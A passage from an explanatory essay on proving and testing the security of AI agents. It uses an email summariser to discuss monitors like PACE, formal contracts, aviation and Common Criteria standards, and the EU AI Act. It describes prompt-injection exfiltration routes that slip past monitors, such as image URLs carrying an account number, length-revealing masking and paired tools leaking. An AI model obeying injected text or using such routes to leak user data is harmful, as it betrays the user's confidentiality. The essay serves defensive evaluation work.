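whether or not the premises are independent. Suppose Alice's doubt is 0.1% for the mathematics, 0.1% for the monitor's code and 2% for each of the seven assumptions. The total is at most 14.2%. Removing all doubt about the mathematics would lower it to 14.1%, while halving the doubt about one assumption would lower it to 13.2%. Such figures are guesses, and a false premise does not always lead to a leak. They are still useful for deciding where the next week of work should go, which will seldom be into a second proof of the theorem.

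### When a summary loads an image

An image attack like the one on Copilot would also work on Alice's summariser. If the language model obeys an injection and adds an image to the summary, with the account number in the image's URL, it makes no tool call, so the monitor has nothing to deny. The account number leaks when Alice opens the summary and her mail app fetches the image.

The theorem is still true, and the monitor would still pass its exhaustive test. But the theorem has the form "if the assumptions hold, nothing reaches the attacker", and one of those assumptions, limited observation, does not hold. More work on the proof would not help. Alice has to make the premise true, for instance by displaying summaries as plain text. A tester can then put a test server's address into a summary and watch for a request. Any request refutes the premise. If none arrives, the result supports the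 premise only for that version of the app and the kinds of content tried. Somebody should keep watching the network logs, because fonts and link previews can also trigger requests and the next update may bring back images.

Other assumptions fail just as easily. According to Dongol, the argument breaks if a memory feature retrieves text from earlier sessions or a browser bypasses the monitor. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted channel. These are all normal product features, and a developer could add any of them without knowing that a proof holds only without it.

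Reviewers also cannot approve new tools one at a time. Dongol's unfenced summariser is secure with only Inbox, because it cannot send anything, and with only Fetch, because it never reads the attacker's email, but it leaks when it has both. Whoever maintains Alice's assistant therefore needs to recheck the whole argument whenever the set of tools changes.

### Two papers that label their claims

Outsiders can fill in a table like Alice's only if developers say what each claim is based on. Two papers from 2026 are unusually clear about this, but both also show how far a proof can be from a working system.

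*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor that makes two checks just before each tool call. The path check builds a graph of the data that led to the call. If a path runs from secret or untrusted data to a harmful effect, the monitor looks for a way to cut it. The authority check compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised.

The theorems about the running monitor rest on numbered assumptions. H1 to H5 concern the implementation. For example, H2 is complete mediation, and H3 is that every secret, untrusted source and unsafe effect has been labeled. A1 to A9 concern a stronger protocol for systems spread over several machines, and include the assumption that attackers cannot forge log entries.

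Li and colleagues also identify premises that no automatic check covers, including that the labels on tools correctly describe their effects and that an action meant to cut a path actually does. For example, replacing an account number with the same number of asterisks does not cut the path, because it reveals the account number's length. PACE's verifier recomputes each decision, but it uses the same labels and rules as the program it checks, so both would miss anything those labels and rules omit.

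The proofs and the experiments concern different configurations. The strongest theorems cover PACE-C, in which the monitor always carries out the cut. All the experiments used PACE-P, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check accepts it. PACE-P therefore lacks the general guarantee against forbidden paths, but it is much more useful than the path check alone. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, the path check alone reduced the completion rate from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the full PACE-P system completed 67.2%.

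The best evidence for PACE-P is an adaptive attack on 30 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker's goal was outside what the user had authorised. The attack succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE-P, which gives a 95% interval of 0% to 11.4% for the success rate against PACE-P. Weak attacks don't explain this result, because the agent requested the harmful call 157 times and the monitor blocked every request. But the search had only 50 runs per case and used one language model. It also left out harmful goals within the user's authorisation, such as a payment to the wrong person when the user has asked for a payment. In the worst group of AgentDojo's standard attacks, 8.1% succeeded against PACE-P when the agent used GPT-5.6 Luna.

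*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, May 2026) had gone further and labelled individual claims. It studies agents that test a client's computer systems by attacking them and must stay within agreed limits. In the main example, the agent may only read pages on the client's subdomains, may make at most 10,000 requests, and may report only to the operator's dashboard. A monitor checks each action against this contract. The paper marks every definition and theorem that has a counterpart in Lean 4 with "L4", and an appendix names the Lean theorem and notes what it leaves out. For instance, Lean did not verify the running times given with the proof that a computer can always check the contract.

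David and colleagues also sort guarantees by strength. Keeping requests within the client's domain is provable, even against an attacker who sees all the agent's traffic. Detecting a malicious payload inside a permitted request is best-effort, and preventing leaks through timing or hidden content is out of scope. Whoever deploys the system must also ensure three things that Lean does not prove: every real effect appears as a correct event, every event reaches the monitor before the effect happens, and the events declare all the disclosures that the contract is meant to control.

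Alice would need to read these conditions closely, because an event in the example records a request's destination, port, method and size, but not the rest of the web address. Suppose her contract allowed a weather site whose logs the attacker could read. The monitor could not distinguish a request with her account number at the end of the address from an ordinary request for the forecast.

The L4 mark certifies only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so it is also easy to overrate. One marked theorem states that a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if the rule meets two conditions. Its assumptions are that every enforceable rule meets the conditions and that every rule meeting them is enforceable, which together are the conclusion. David and colleagues call the theorem a schema and say that its assumptions need separate proofs. The paper also reports no experiments, so it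 provides no evidence that a real system meets the three obligations.

### Older standards for mixed evidence

Security evaluators combined proofs with tests long before language models existed. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. The lowest, EAL1, requires functional testing. EAL4 requires a methodical design, tests and review, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below, so a product at EAL7 still undergoes tests, including penetration testing that assumes a highly capable attacker.

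The evaluators work from the security target, in which the developer lists the threats and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. The level indicates how thoroughly they checked the product against that document, so a product can earn a fairly high level even if the document claims little. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against requirements written for a well-managed community of non-hostile users, so its rating would be of little use to Alice, whose threat model starts with a hostile stranger.

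DO-178C is the civil aviation standard for onboard software, and its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets formal analysis replace some tests and reviews. The manufacturer must show that the method is sound and justify every assumption behind the analysis. When engineers test a program, they measure which parts of the code the tests reached, which exposes missing requirements and code that serves no purpose. A proof does not run the code, so DO-333 requires other ways of finding these problems. Some tests on the actual hardware are still required, because a proof cannot establish that the computer behaves as the formal model assumes. Before DO-333, Airbus had replaced unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, with proofs for parts of the A380's software.

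DO-333 is a better example for agents than the Common Criteria, which reduce many kinds of evidence to one numbered level. DO-333 requires the manufacturer to state which test each proof replaces and what still needs testing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is much vaguer. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist outsiders who try to exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks on confidentiality and against inputs designed to make an AI model err. This seems to cover prompt injection, though the article does not use the term. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage benchmarks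 for accuracy and robustness. The article does not mention formal proof. In August 2026, after the EU had amended other parts of the law, the website artificialintelligenceact.eu gave the same wording on resistance to attack.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply are late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that come under the EU safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The amendments also added a provision on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act,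 the EU's law on the security of digital products. According to Digital Policy Alert, that provision has applied since 2 August 2026.

Alice's summariser probably won't count as high-risk. Summarising private email is not among the listed uses, and according to the amending regulation, AI intended solely to assist users does not perform a safety function. If an employer used a similar assistant to sort job applications, Article 15 would apply, but the provider would still have to decide whether "appropriate" required a proof, a benchmark or both.

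### When to demand a proof

A customer should demand a proof when someone can define the bad event exactly, the code that has to prevent it is small, the harm is severe, and attackers can adapt. Alice's claim meets all four conditions. The bad event is a request that reaches the attacker with her account number in it, the monitor is tiny, she cannot take back a leaked number, and the attacker can keep rewriting the email.

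If the code is too large to verify, the best response is often to change the design. Nobody can prove much about a whole email assistant, but a developer can move the decision to send data into a monitor of a few dozen lines and prove properties of the monitor.

A measured rate is the right claim when individual mistakes are tolerable and nobody is searching for the inputs that cause them. Suppose the assistant gets one summary in 200 wrong. If Alice reads ten summaries a day, she will see a wrong one about every three weeks, which she may well accept. The same rate would be far too high for leaks, because an attacker who sent 200 emails would have about a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. A claim about usefulness should also be a rate, such as the share of harmless requests that the monitor blocks.

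Security claims are difficult to support when the attacker adapts and the bad event cannot be formally defined. For example, an attacker's email might cause the language model to leave a deadline out of its summary, which would mislead Alice. No formula separates misleading summaries from fair ones, so a proof is not available, and an average error rate on ordinary emails does not show what an attacker can do. The best available claim is a success rate for skilled attackers who know the defence, reported with their budget. Alice should then limit the harm a misleading summary can do, for example by opening the original email before she acts on anything important.

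Many products need both kinds of claim. A bank could reasonably demand a proof that a bill-paying assistant sends no payment above €500 without the customer's approval. Below that limit, the bank can only measure how often the assistant picks the right invoice, because that depends on how well the language model reads. If a supplier promises that no email can cause a wrong payment and offers a benchmark score as evidence, the bank should ask the supplier to restate the promise as a rate.
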